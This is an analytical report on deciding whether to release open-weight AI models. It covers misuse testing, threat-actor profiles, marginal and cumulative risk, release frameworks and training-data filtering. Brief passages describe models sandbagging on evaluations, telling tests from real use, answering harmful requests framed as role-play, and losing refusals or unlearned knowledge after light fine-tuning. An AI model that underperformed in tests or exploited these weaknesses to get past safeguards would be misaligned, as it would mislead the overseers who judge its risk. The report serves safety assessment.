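The four outside organisations each tested for a different problem. Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might deceive people or sabotage their work. Together, their tests were broader than OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, but only FAR.AI's covered the same dangers. Because their subjects were separate, the four also could not check one another's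 results.

Thinking Machines Lab tested versions of Inkling with their refusals suppressed to estimate what the model could do without safeguards, according to its model card. This test is important, but a serious misuser might also train the model to get better at a harmful task, as OpenAI did in its tests of gpt-oss. Thinking Machines Lab describes its fine-tuning study as an attempt to draw out worst-case capabilities, which suggests a similar aim. The model card doesn't state the budget, skills or training data that the company assumed a misuser would have.

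The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. It considered not only whether Inkling was more capable than its rivals, but also whether the model's handling of images and audio, or the ease of adapting and running it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. This was sensible, because a slightly weaker model that is much easier to run could help more misusers. Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised processors, far more than a home computer has, although people can rent such machines.

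Outsiders can check part of the argument using the model card, which shows that several open-weight rivals already did better than Inkling on general tests. On Terminal-Bench, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands to a computer, Inkling scored 63.8% and GLM 5.2 scored 82.7%. Someone who wanted the strongest open-weight model for hacking would probably not choose Inkling. These scores are weaker evidence about biology, where a model could know more or less than its general ability suggests.

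The card also reports that Inkling sometimes answers harmful requests when the user frames them as role-play or asks indirectly. It advises developers to put filters around the model instead of relying on its refusals, but this advice, like DeepSeek's similar advice about R1, does nothing to stop a misuser.

### Describing the misuser

OpenAI imagined a misuser with more than a million dollars. A test designed around that person may greatly overestimate what a lone fraudster could do and underestimate what a government weapons programme could do. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes that developers describe the misusers they are worried about before they design their tests. Each profile rates an imagined misuser on six attributes, each with four or five levels.

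| Attribute | What it covers | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill at using and altering AI models | Writing prompts in an existing application | Making advances that are new to the field |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knowledge of, for example, biology or hacking, without AI | No relevant knowledge | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | How people work together | One person or a very small group | An institution of 100 or more |
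| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already available | What any member of the public can get | Large facilities that can operate for a long time |
| Financial capacity | Money | Less than $1,000 | $10 million or more |
| Time horizon | How long the effort can last | Less than a day | More than six months |

The combination of ratings matters more than any single one. A small extremist group might have little money and no laboratory but know a lot about chemistry and be willing to work for months. Describing the group as a "low-skilled actor" would hide this combination of strengths and weaknesses.

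Profiles also affect practical choices in testing, such as how many attempts the model gets at each task. Five might be realistic for someone in a hurry, and a hundred for someone with time and money. Whether the estimate of 367 attempts for gpt-oss is alarming or reassuring depends on which person the developer has in mind.

In the gpt-oss study, OpenAI assumes a misuser with a high level of technical skill and a seven-figure budget, but Wallace and colleagues do not specify how long this person would work or whether they would have a laboratory. The researchers also note that assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice probably has, yet OpenAI's High level in biology concerns help for novices.

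A skilled group could retrain an open-weight model and post the result online for novices to download. The developer should therefore write one profile for whoever alters the model and another for whoever uses the altered copy. The novice needs much less money and technical skill than the group, but still needs materials and somewhere to work.

Developers' current descriptions of potential misusers vary widely. Zhang examined the published safety policies of 12 companies. Magic, which develops AI for programming, described a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing to attack critical infrastructure. Amazon's policy on biological and similar weapons refers only to a non-expert in the subject. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia did not describe a misuser. Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published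 nothing of this kind, although they have the least control over who uses their models.

Zhang based the levels on earlier research into terrorism, weapons and cyberattacks, and did not test whether profiles lead to better predictions. A profile also leaves out how many such people exist and whether they want to cause harm. It is mainly useful for making assumptions visible. Two companies can report the same test result while assuming very different misusers, and readers need to know what each company assumed before they compare the results.

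### How reliable tests before release are

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests and how they behave in use. Tests often fail to measure the skill they are meant to. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model may find the right answer by a shortcut and score higher than its skill warrants. Models can also do worse in a test than they could elsewhere, which researchers call sandbagging. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

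Worst-case fine-tuning may reduce sandbagging, because the training rewards the model for doing well. It cannot correct a test that measures the wrong skill.

Test scores are also a poor guide to how a model will behave after people adapt it. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored similarly to the more reliable models on standard tests. This is a particular problem for models with open weights, because people who fine-tune a model for harmless reasons can change it in ways its developer never tested.

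Unlike a fixed list of questions, human testers can adapt to the model and look for unexpected behavior. Their results depend on who they are, their instructions and tools, and how many attempts they make. The model may still be dangerous even if they find nothing. Bengio and colleagues point out that software testers often miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources.

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous, but "cannot show that it is safe". Zhang quotes him, along with Anthropic's admission the same month that, after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A developer releasing open weights has to settle such doubts before release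 or accept them.

In an uplift trial, some participants use a model and others do the same tasks without it. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial run by Scale AI, SecureBio, the University of Oxford and the University of California, Berkeley. Novices who could use several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity tasks as novices with only an internet search. Such a trial is better evidence of how much models help novices than a model's score alone, because it shows whether people can use the answers. But the result depends on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they do, and completing a test task is far from making a weapon.

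Despite these weaknesses, a bad test result, such as a model guiding novices through a dangerous task, is a strong reason not to publish the weights. A good result is weaker evidence that publishing is safe, and how much it should count depends on how hard the testers tried to make the model do harm.

### How much developers publish

Models' general ability is much easier to compare than their safety. CTC Sentinel (2026), a terrorism journal published at the US military academy at West Point, observes that public rankings of ability change within hours of a release. Developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and usually decide for themselves whether to publish the results. Zhang notes that California and the European Union now require some documentation, but this has mostly meant disclosing how a company manages risk.

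Casper and colleagues looked at the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded families of open-weight models released between January and October 2025. Only the gpt-oss reports described tests of what the model could do after tampering. They also checked reports for image and video models commonly used to make deepfakes, and none mentioned such tests.

| Release | Worst-case tests described | What the developer published |
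|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (2025) | Retraining to remove refusals and improve skills in biology and hacking | A separate paper with the assumed misuser, comparison models, scores and limitations |
| Inkling (2026) | A fine-tuning study and versions with refusals suppressed | Short summaries and the names of the outside testers; the model card gives no scores for dangerous capabilities |
| Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and six other families (2025) | None | Technical reports that do not mention such tests |

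Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may have run tests without reporting them. An expensive study would also make little sense for some of the smaller models on the list. That justification is much weaker for DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open-weight models of its time.

Closed-model companies often don't test versions of their models trained for a particular dangerous task. A former OpenAI researcher argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and that there was limited evidence it was running them. The gpt-oss paper is good evidence that OpenAI ran them at least once.

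Developers have a reason to say little, because a detailed account of a worst-case test could help someone repeat it. But Wallace and colleagues published the scores from their test, along with its assumptions and weaknesses, without revealing the details of the training. Thinking Machines Lab could probably have done the same for Inkling. Inkling's model card does include scores for refusal tests, but these are less useful for judging an open-weight release.

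### What small teams and code-only projects can afford

Few small teams could repeat OpenAI's study, because they lack the company's training methods and probably could not pay a dozen biologists to provide a human comparison. They can still run the cheaper parts. Public tests exist for knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber weapons and for hacking skills, and running them on a team's own model costs little more than the computing.

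Many small teams start from someone else's open-weight model, so they can run the same tests on the original and on their own version. If the scores are about the same, releasing the new version probably adds little danger, since the original is already public. A team that has trained its model on chemistry papers or software flaws should expect a difference and look more carefully, ideally with help from someone who works in that field.

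Testing a model after tampering takes more skill but need not cost much, because simple fine-tuning is cheap. Casper and colleagues mention two toolkits for this, though neither covers every way someone could alter a model. Researchers also disagree about which attacks to test. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* lists worst-case and marginal risk among the questions the lab wants studied, including how quickly safeguards weaken as an attacker spends more time, data or effort. A grant could help a small team do this kind of work, but few teams will get one in time for their next release.

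Tests for chatbots are of little use for a voice-cloning model or a face-swapping program. The developers could instead time how long someone who has never used the system takes to make a convincing copy of a consenting colleague's voice or face. This would take an afternoon, and they would learn more about likely misuse than from a demonstration by the people who built the system.

A project that publishes only code has no weights to retrain, so the danger depends on the model or data that users add. Developers of an AI agent that looks for security holes, for example, should test its code on practice systems with the strongest model they can get, not just the one in their paper, and test again when better models appear.

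Zhang's six attributes are useful here too, and filling in a profile takes little effort. For published code, the most important attribute is usually technical sophistication. Publishing code changes little if the only people who can get it working could have written it themselves.

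## How test results become a decision to release

OpenAI's tests suggested that gpt-oss might add a little to what earlier open-weight models could do in biology. To decide whether to release a model, a developer also has to estimate how much harm people would do with it and how much they would do without it, and judge how much extra harm is acceptable.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it:

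marginal risk = E(harm if released) − E(harm if not released)

Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. A model can contribute to a lot of harm and still have a low marginal risk if the people misusing it would otherwise have used something else.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, one kind of misuse at a time. They adapted the steps from computer security and applied them to two cases.

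| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images altered without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Lone hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups make images of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Assess the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping programs; one Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 images of women |
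| 3. Assess existing defences | Defenders use several layers of protection, run the same tools and pay people who report flaws | Platforms can take images down, but the software runs on ordinary devices |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with an open model | Open models can be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and had already caused real harm |
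| 5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk | Defenders can use the models too, and have better access to their own systems | Stopping the spread of general image models is not feasible; cracking down on specially adapted versions is |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep having better tools and will invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

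Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for the first kind of misuse and considerable for the second. Developers cannot take back released weights in either case, so that alone did not determine the judgments. The main difference was that open models had made it much easier to produce sexual images of a specific person, and victims had few good defences.

The February 2024 judgement about software flaws rests on the assumption that better models will not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption now looks doubtful. According to Thinking Machines Lab, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, and had written working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic had not released the weights, but a developer planning to release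 a model with similar skills could not rely on the 2024 judgement.

The result also depends on what the developer compares the release with. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. But the March 2026 trial that Zhang describes found a large advantage over an internet search. That trial does not measure the marginal risk of a new open-weight model, because a novice in 2026 could already use other models. To do so, researchers would have to give some participants the new model and the rest the best models already available.

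A developer can also compare releasing the weights with offering the same model as a hosted service. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming the hosted version is safe, since its safeguards can fail too. A company that sees a customer using the model to search code for flaws may be unable to tell whether they plan to fix or exploit them.

Kapoor and colleagues used their six steps to check seven earlier studies of misuse, including Ovadya and Whittlestone on voice cloning and Seger and colleagues on cyberattacks. Six of the seven left at least one step incomplete. Those six had not shown that open models added to the risk, though their conclusions could still be right. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face. But the demand for a baseline is reasonable whoever makes it, and Kapoor and colleagues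 found a considerable marginal risk in one of their own two cases.

They also acknowledge that the six steps are not a complete method for deciding on a release. The steps don't show how to weigh the added risk against the benefits, or how to count what people lose if the developer keeps the model private. They cover only kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of.

### An example with invented numbers

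Suppose a small team has built a voice-cloning model and is deciding whether to publish the weights. The numbers here are invented. In the team's country, 1,000 fraudsters already use cloned voices, and each steals $20,000 a year. The team expects 200 of them to switch to the new model and steal 10% more because it sounds better. It also expects 50 new fraudsters, who could not get the older programs to work, to steal $10,000 each.

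| Group | Yearly losses without release | Yearly losses with release |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters who use the older programs | 1,000 × $20,000 = $20.0 million | 800 × $20,000 = $16.0 million |
| Fraudsters who switch | None | 200 × $22,000 = $4.4 million |
| New fraudsters | None | 50 × $10,000 = $0.5 million |
| Total | $20.0 million | $20.9 million |

The marginal risk is $0.9 million a year. People using the new model steal $4.9 million a year, but those who switched to it would have stolen $4 million of that anyway.

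The team probably knows least about the number of new fraudsters, and the result depends heavily on it. If there are 500 instead of 50, the marginal risk rises to $5.4 million. Testing how quickly a beginner can clone a colleague's voice would help the team decide which figure is more plausible.

If another team is certain to release an equally good model in six months, publishing now adds only six months of extra fraud, about $450,000 in total. But the first team has to be confident that the other will release its model regardless, and the other team may be making the same calculation about them.

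Banks might respond to the release by introducing a check that stops a tenth of all voice-cloning fraud. Losses would then fall to about $18.8 million, less than if the team had published nothing. The team can count this reduction in favour of release only if the banks would not have introduced the check otherwise.

Even with an accurate estimate of marginal risk, the team would still have to weigh the money people would lose to the extra fraud against the model's value to a mostly different group of people, such as patients who are losing their speech.

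Expected harm is even harder to use for rare catastrophes. If a release adds a one-in-a-million chance each year of an attack that kills a million people, it adds one expected death a year. If that probability could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the expected toll ranges from one death a century to 100 a year. Nobody can measure such a small probability well, which is probably one reason labs set limits on what a model can do instead of calculating expected deaths.

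### How small increases add up

Imagine that every developer follows a rule that allows a release if it raises the total risk by no more than 5%. Ten developers each release a model in turn, and each model adds 5% to the level before it. Every release passes, but the total risk grows to

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times its original level, an increase of 63%. A single model that raised the risk by 63% would have failed. The rule lets this happen because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next.

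The calculation assumes that defences stay the same. If better defences cut the risk by about 5% between releases, the total hardly changes. So the rule is not always dangerous, but a developer that looks only at its own model cannot tell whether defences are improving fast enough.

Thinking Machines Lab used a moving baseline when it asked whether Inkling would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. It went ahead partly because defenders were already dealing with models at or above Inkling's level. The argument is sound for Inkling, but the tenth developer in the example could make nearly the same one. The company accepts that its approach will have to change as its models get closer to the most capable ones.

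One fix is to measure every release against the risk on a fixed date and cap the total increase. With a cap of 20%, the first three releases in the example would pass because they raise the risk by a total of 16%, but the fourth would fail because it would bring the total to 22%. The cap is necessary even with a fixed date, since ten releases that each add 5% of the original risk would together add 50%. But a cap favors whoever releases first, and someone has to track the total across competing companies. Blocking the fourth model may also protect few people if attackers can do almost as much with the first three.

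Another fix is an absolute limit, under which a developer will not release a model that can, for example, guide a novice through making a known biological weapon, regardless of what other models can do. A developer can apply this limit alone, without estimating the total risk. But if a rival has already released such a model, withholding another one does less good. A limit on catastrophic abilities also does nothing to stop fraud and other smaller harms from adding up.

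A less demanding option is to review the rule periodically. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers check whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has changed the appropriate threshold, because small increases can compound even when each release looks acceptable. This would help only if a developer were willing to tighten the rule while its own models were improving.

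### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Whether risk accumulates depends partly on whether defenders learn as much from each release as attackers do. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) analysed what determines which side benefits more from published research. Publication helps attackers less if they would soon have made the same discovery themselves or if they lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders more if it leads more people to look for a solution, a good solution exists, and defenders can deploy it cheaply wherever people need it.

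Software flaws often meet these conditions, because a browser maker can send a patch to millions of computers. Keeping a flaw secret might leave it open to a criminal who has already found it.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers borrowed ideas about publication from debates in computer security, and that they should not assume the same conclusion holds for AI. A voice-cloning scam works because people trust a familiar voice on the telephone, and neither a software update nor a perfect repair to the model would change that. Banks can adopt new procedures and families can agree on a code word, but these defences take time and many people will never hear of them. Seger and colleagues also objected to the comparison with software, but on the grounds that developers have trouble repairing the model.

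A few organisations can protect everyone else from some kinds of AI misuse. An email filter can block a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. Companies that make DNA to order can check orders for dangerous sequences. For each kind of misuse, a developer should therefore ask who would have to act and how long that would take, since knowing only whether the harm is technical or social is not enough to determine this.

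Software security may also be a less reassuring precedent than it was in 2020. Defenders can use AI to find and patch flaws, but Thinking Machines Lab notes that attackers could use the same abilities to speed up attacks on large numbers of unpatched systems. A model that finds flaws faster than organisations install patches could help attackers more than defenders, even though every flaw has a fix.

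Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend asking what rule the whole field should follow. They are answering authors who argue, as the deepfake developers did, that others will publish similar work anyway. An author who follows a stricter rule alone loses credit and may prevent very little, so the question is more useful to conferences, journals and large labs, whose policies affect what many other people publish.

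### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework specifically for open-weight models close to the most capable in the world. It appeared in November 2026 and is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models. They recommend judging a release on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | How open weights affect it |
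|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where and under what oversight people use the model | People can run it anywhere, so the developer cannot enforce limits or monitor use |
| Threat source | Who or what could cause the harm | Everyone gets access at once, from ordinary users to groups as well equipped as the developer |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without further safeguards | The developer must judge what a skilled group could get from the model by retraining it |
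| Societal resilience | How well society can withstand and recover from the harm | Defenders can build their own protections, but may not do so fast enough |

The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and resilience determines how much of that risk society can absorb. A release crosses the threshold when the risk exceeds what society can absorb.

Tse and colleagues conclude that open-weight models need lower capability limits than closed ones. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model could help 100 people carry out serious cyberattacks, and that a company hosting it can stop 90 of them with filters and account checks. If the company publishes the weights, those safeguards no longer apply and all 100 can use the model. Some may also retrain it and make it more dangerous. To keep the number of successful attackers at ten, the company would have to release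 a less capable model.

The size of the gap depends on how well the hosted safeguards work. If the company could stop only ten of the 100 attackers, there would be much less reason to treat open weights differently. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that customers can sometimes remove a closed model's safeguards through a fine-tuning service. They also think open testing by many people might eventually justify higher limits for open models. But they give no figure for how much lower the limit for open models should be now.

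After the assessment, the developer places the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable, even from copies that someone has altered to cause harm. The developer can release the weights with documentation and then watch for reports of problems.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms take further measures. The developer should restrict access or widen it in stages.
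- **Red:** The model crosses a limit for a particular danger, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The developer should suspend or postpone release. If the danger becomes clear only after release, other organisations will have to help contain it.

Open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone, because identity checks, filters and monitoring can manage the risk only while the company hosts the model. For an open-weight developer, yellow therefore usually means keeping the weights from the general public for now, as Z.ai did while security partners examined GLM-5.3.

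Tse and colleagues recommend "a holistic judgment" across the four dimensions instead of a separate test for each. This avoids false precision but relies heavily on reviewers' discretion. The framework has no scale for measuring resilience and no formula for weighing it against capability, so two careful reviewers could put the same model in different zones. Resilience also varies between countries, while anyone in the world can download the weights. A developer that judges by its own country's defences may be wrong about the risk elsewhere, but judging by the least prepared country could rule out releasing almost any capable model.

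The framework's red-zone limits are fixed and describe outcomes that are unacceptable whatever other models can do, but the amount of testing it requires depends on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model more capable than those needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation. As closed models improve, a model with the same abilities will therefore need less scrutiny. That is reasonable if defences have improved too, but the comparison does not show whether they have.

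### Two labs' thresholds

Labs that publish their own rules also differ in the baseline they compare a model with. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. It includes only "net new" outcomes, meaning people could not currently cause them at the same scale or cost without general-purpose AI. This baseline is nearly fixed, because it does not rise when another company releases a model.

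Meta rates each model before adding safeguards. A model is "High" if deploying it could substantially contribute to one of Meta's threat scenarios. One scenario is finding and exploiting flaws in popular software that would take teams of human experts a month or more to find, at a much lower cost than is possible without advanced AI. A model is "Critical" if developing it further could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if deploying it could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce that risk in the planned deployment. Meta may deploy a High or Critical model only after safeguards reduce its risk to "Moderate or lower".

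Meta treats open release as one of several types of deployment and judges whether the safeguards are adequate for the type it has planned, rather than setting the separate, lower limit for open weights that Tse and colleagues recommend. The result could be much the same. Meta could presumably offer a model rated High on its own servers with filters and account checks, but those would not count as safeguards for a public download. A downloadable model would need safeguards that survive retraining, which nobody yet knows how to build reliably.

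The rule still depends on the word "substantially", which Meta doesn't quantify. It is also narrow, so a release could make sexual deepfakes much easier to produce without crossing any of these thresholds, although Meta says that other processes deal with harms outside the framework and that its final decision may consider them.

| Question | Meta | Thinking Machines Lab (for Inkling) |
|---|---|---|
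| What does the lab compare the model with? | What people can do without general-purpose AI | Existing open-weight models |
| When is the risk too high? | When the model could still substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario after safeguards | When release would probably add material risk |
| How does the lab allow for open weights? | It judges safeguards by the planned type of deployment | It also tests versions that no longer refuse harmful requests |

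Thinking Machines Lab has not yet set out a full standard. It says it still has to work out what evidence would justify wider access, how to allow for uncertainty, what should make it stop, and how to measure whether society is ready. This is unusually candid, but it means that outsiders who can assess the Inkling decision still can't predict the next one.

Under its rule, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a large model for programming and for carrying out tasks with software tools, on 15 October 2026. According to Chen (2026), in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, Meta said that it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Meta has kept its more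 advanced Muse Wonder model closed. That fits a policy of holding back the most dangerous models, but it would also make sense if Meta wanted to sell access to its best model.

### Who signs off

At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's initial rating. Once the safeguards are in place and reviewers have assessed the remaining risk, either official can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. Meta says elsewhere that deployment requires the Chief AI Officer's approval, so the director probably cannot release a model over the chief's objection.

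Both officials work for Meta, the company that wants to release the model. Meta is developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of the framework, anonymously if they wish. The reports will go to both officials and an internal governance team, so an employee who thinks one of the officials approved a dangerous model may not trust the procedure.

In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg promised more independent oversight. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases meet them. The news site Sources describes the body as a new, independent committee of Meta's board of directors. Approving the criteria is a real power, but different from approving each release. For open weights, the timing of the review also matters, because a committee that finds a breach after publication cannot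 get the weights back.

Outsiders know less about how most other developers decide. Solaiman and colleagues wrote in 2025 that developers rarely, if ever, share their release decision processes. They made the point in passing and cited a 2023 index of how much AI companies disclose, so it is weak evidence about practice in late 2026. Meta's framework is at least a partial exception, and OpenAI disclosed that its Safety Advisory Group had reviewed the gpt-oss tests.

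A published procedure shows how a company intends to decide, but outsiders also need to know how it applied the procedure to a particular model. Meta has promised a report with each release of a frontier model, open or closed, that gives the test results and the reasons for its decision. The company may remove trade secrets but says it will explain these cuts as far as it safely can. The reports would be more useful if Meta also disclosed how close the model came to the next threshold and whether any reviewer had objected.

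An individual author or small project often has nobody else to approve a release. The author can still write down who might misuse the work, what those people could do without it, and why release seems justified. A colleague can then object to particular assumptions before the files are public.

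## Changing the model or its licence before release

When tests show that a model is too dangerous to publish, the developer can keep it private, or change it and test it again. Tse and colleagues recommend making further changes until the risk is acceptable. This is attractive because most users never need the dangerous ability. An accountant, for example, has no use for help with growing viruses. But once the model is released, the changes have to remain effective on other people's computers for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

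The choice also depends on whether the developer can separate the dangerous ability from the useful ones. Kyutai could hold back the part of its speech model that copied a voice because the rest worked without it. Language models normally have no such part, because no particular group of weights holds everything a model knows about a subject. Some researchers have tried to confine selected abilities during training to separate modules that the developer can leave out of the release. According to Tse and colleagues, this has worked only at small scale so far.

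### Why trained refusals do not last

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous questions after it has learned nearly everything else. This training changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place, so a little fine-tuning is enough to undo the refusals.

"Unlearning" methods are meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that these methods have tended to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that very little further training can bring it back, even when the new examples are unrelated to it.

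Users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, because fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes erodes them. A company that adapts a model to answer customers' questions may end up with one that refuses less than the original. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards adds more dangerous ability in larger models than in smaller ones.

Refusals are still worth having in an open-weight model because they stop casual misusers and people who never alter the model. The table compares refusals with other changes a developer can make.

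| Change | When the developer makes it | What a misuser must do to get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous text from the training data | Before training | Find the missing material, then teach it to the model or supply it with each request |
| Training the model to refuse or to forget | After most of the training | Train the model a little more |
| Supplying a separate program that screens requests and answers | At release | Leave the program out |
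| Forbidding harmful uses in the licence | At release | Ignore the licence and avoid being noticed |

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A model that was never trained on text about a subject has no hidden knowledge of it to recover. The leaders of the deepfake project rejected a filter because anyone could delete it from open code, but deleting code cannot restore knowledge the model never had. Someone who wanted to misuse the model would have to gather the material, which takes some expertise, and then pay for enough training for the model to learn it.

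O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on language models with 6.9 billion weights. They trained some models on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. To filter the data, they used a keyword search to pick out suspicious documents, then a small trained model to judge those more carefully. Because most of the text never reached the slower model, filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

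The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what earlier safeguards added after training had withstood. The filtered models performed no worse on unrelated subjects.

This is much better than any result for refusals, but it comes from small models. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, described below, has about 400 times as many weights. A larger model may need fewer mentions of a fact to learn it and may be better at working out a missing fact from related ones, so the few documents a filter misses could matter more. The tests also used questions about related biology instead of weapons, because nobody wants to publish the real questions.

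Anthropic reported a smaller effect in the same month. Its researchers filtered text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of the training data, which cut the model's lead over random guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by about a third. The reduction is useful, but the model still had much of this knowledge.

Filtering can also make a model less useful for legitimate research in the filtered subject, which scores on unrelated subjects don't measure. A vaccine researcher, for example, may need the papers that a filter removes. The researcher could give the model those papers later, but someone who wants to misuse it could do the same.

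### Why halving the biology data changed little in gpt-oss

OpenAI's experience seems to suggest the opposite. Wallace and colleagues found in their study of gpt-oss that roughly halving some of the biology data in training had no clear effect.

The two findings are compatible because important facts appear in many documents, so removing half of the text on a subject still leaves many documents that contain them. If 200 documents explain how a virus enters a cell and the developer removes 100, the model still trains on the other 100. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on their subject, so their models had little text left to learn it from.

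The tests probably matter too. A model cannot answer a question about an obscure fact it has never read, but it may find the mistake in a laboratory procedure by reasoning from general chemistry and biology. Several of OpenAI's tests required this kind of reasoning, and no sensible filter would remove general chemistry from the training data. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss to use a web browser for biology questions, which would help fill gaps in its knowledge.

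To find out which explanation is right, a developer would have to train a model as large as gpt-oss on data with nearly all the dangerous text removed, then retrain it as intensively as OpenAI did. Until someone does this, the gpt-oss result is a good reason to distrust light filtering but provides little evidence about thorough filtering.

### Information that users supply later

O'Brien and colleagues found that the models they trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when it was included in the request. A model trained without information about a pathogen can still explain a paper about it, compare two procedures and answer follow-up questions if the user supplies the text. Many current models can process several books' worth of text at once, and a model connected to a search engine can retrieve the text without the user's help.

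A misuser still has to know what to look for and be able to find it, so filtering should hinder novices more than experts and work best when the crucial information is hard to obtain. It does much less to limit an ability that depends mainly on reasoning well about material anyone can find.

Filtering the training data limits what a model knows but not what it does with information it receives. O'Brien and colleagues therefore combined filtering with "circuit breaking", a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful material. However, circuit breaking is added after the main training, so someone with the weights can try to train it away.

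Tse and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that researchers have not established which training texts produce which abilities. A developer can make a reasonable list of documents about dangerous pathogens, but listing the documents that make a model good at hacking is much harder, because finding a flaw in a program draws on the same understanding as fixing one.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

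The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest open-weight models, in October 2026. The company deliberately made the model worse at hacking before releasing the weights. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of the company's earlier model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training, which is the training done after a model first learns from a huge collection of text.

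In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training increased, although the company had not set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the open release, Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

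Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the removals. Each model had to attack software, such as the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), that contained a recently disclosed flaw and had its defences switched on. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It had three attempts at each task and succeeded if it could make the program run any code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for two other open models.

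| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

After the removals, the model failed 19% of the tasks, up from 9.5%. The extra training had raised its score 57 points above K3's, and the removals lowered it by less than 10 points. Maier observes that 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download.

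Even the drop of 9.5 points is uncertain, because the test was probably small. All four scores match a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. A test of 42 or 63 tasks could give the same percentages, but if there were 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removals, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

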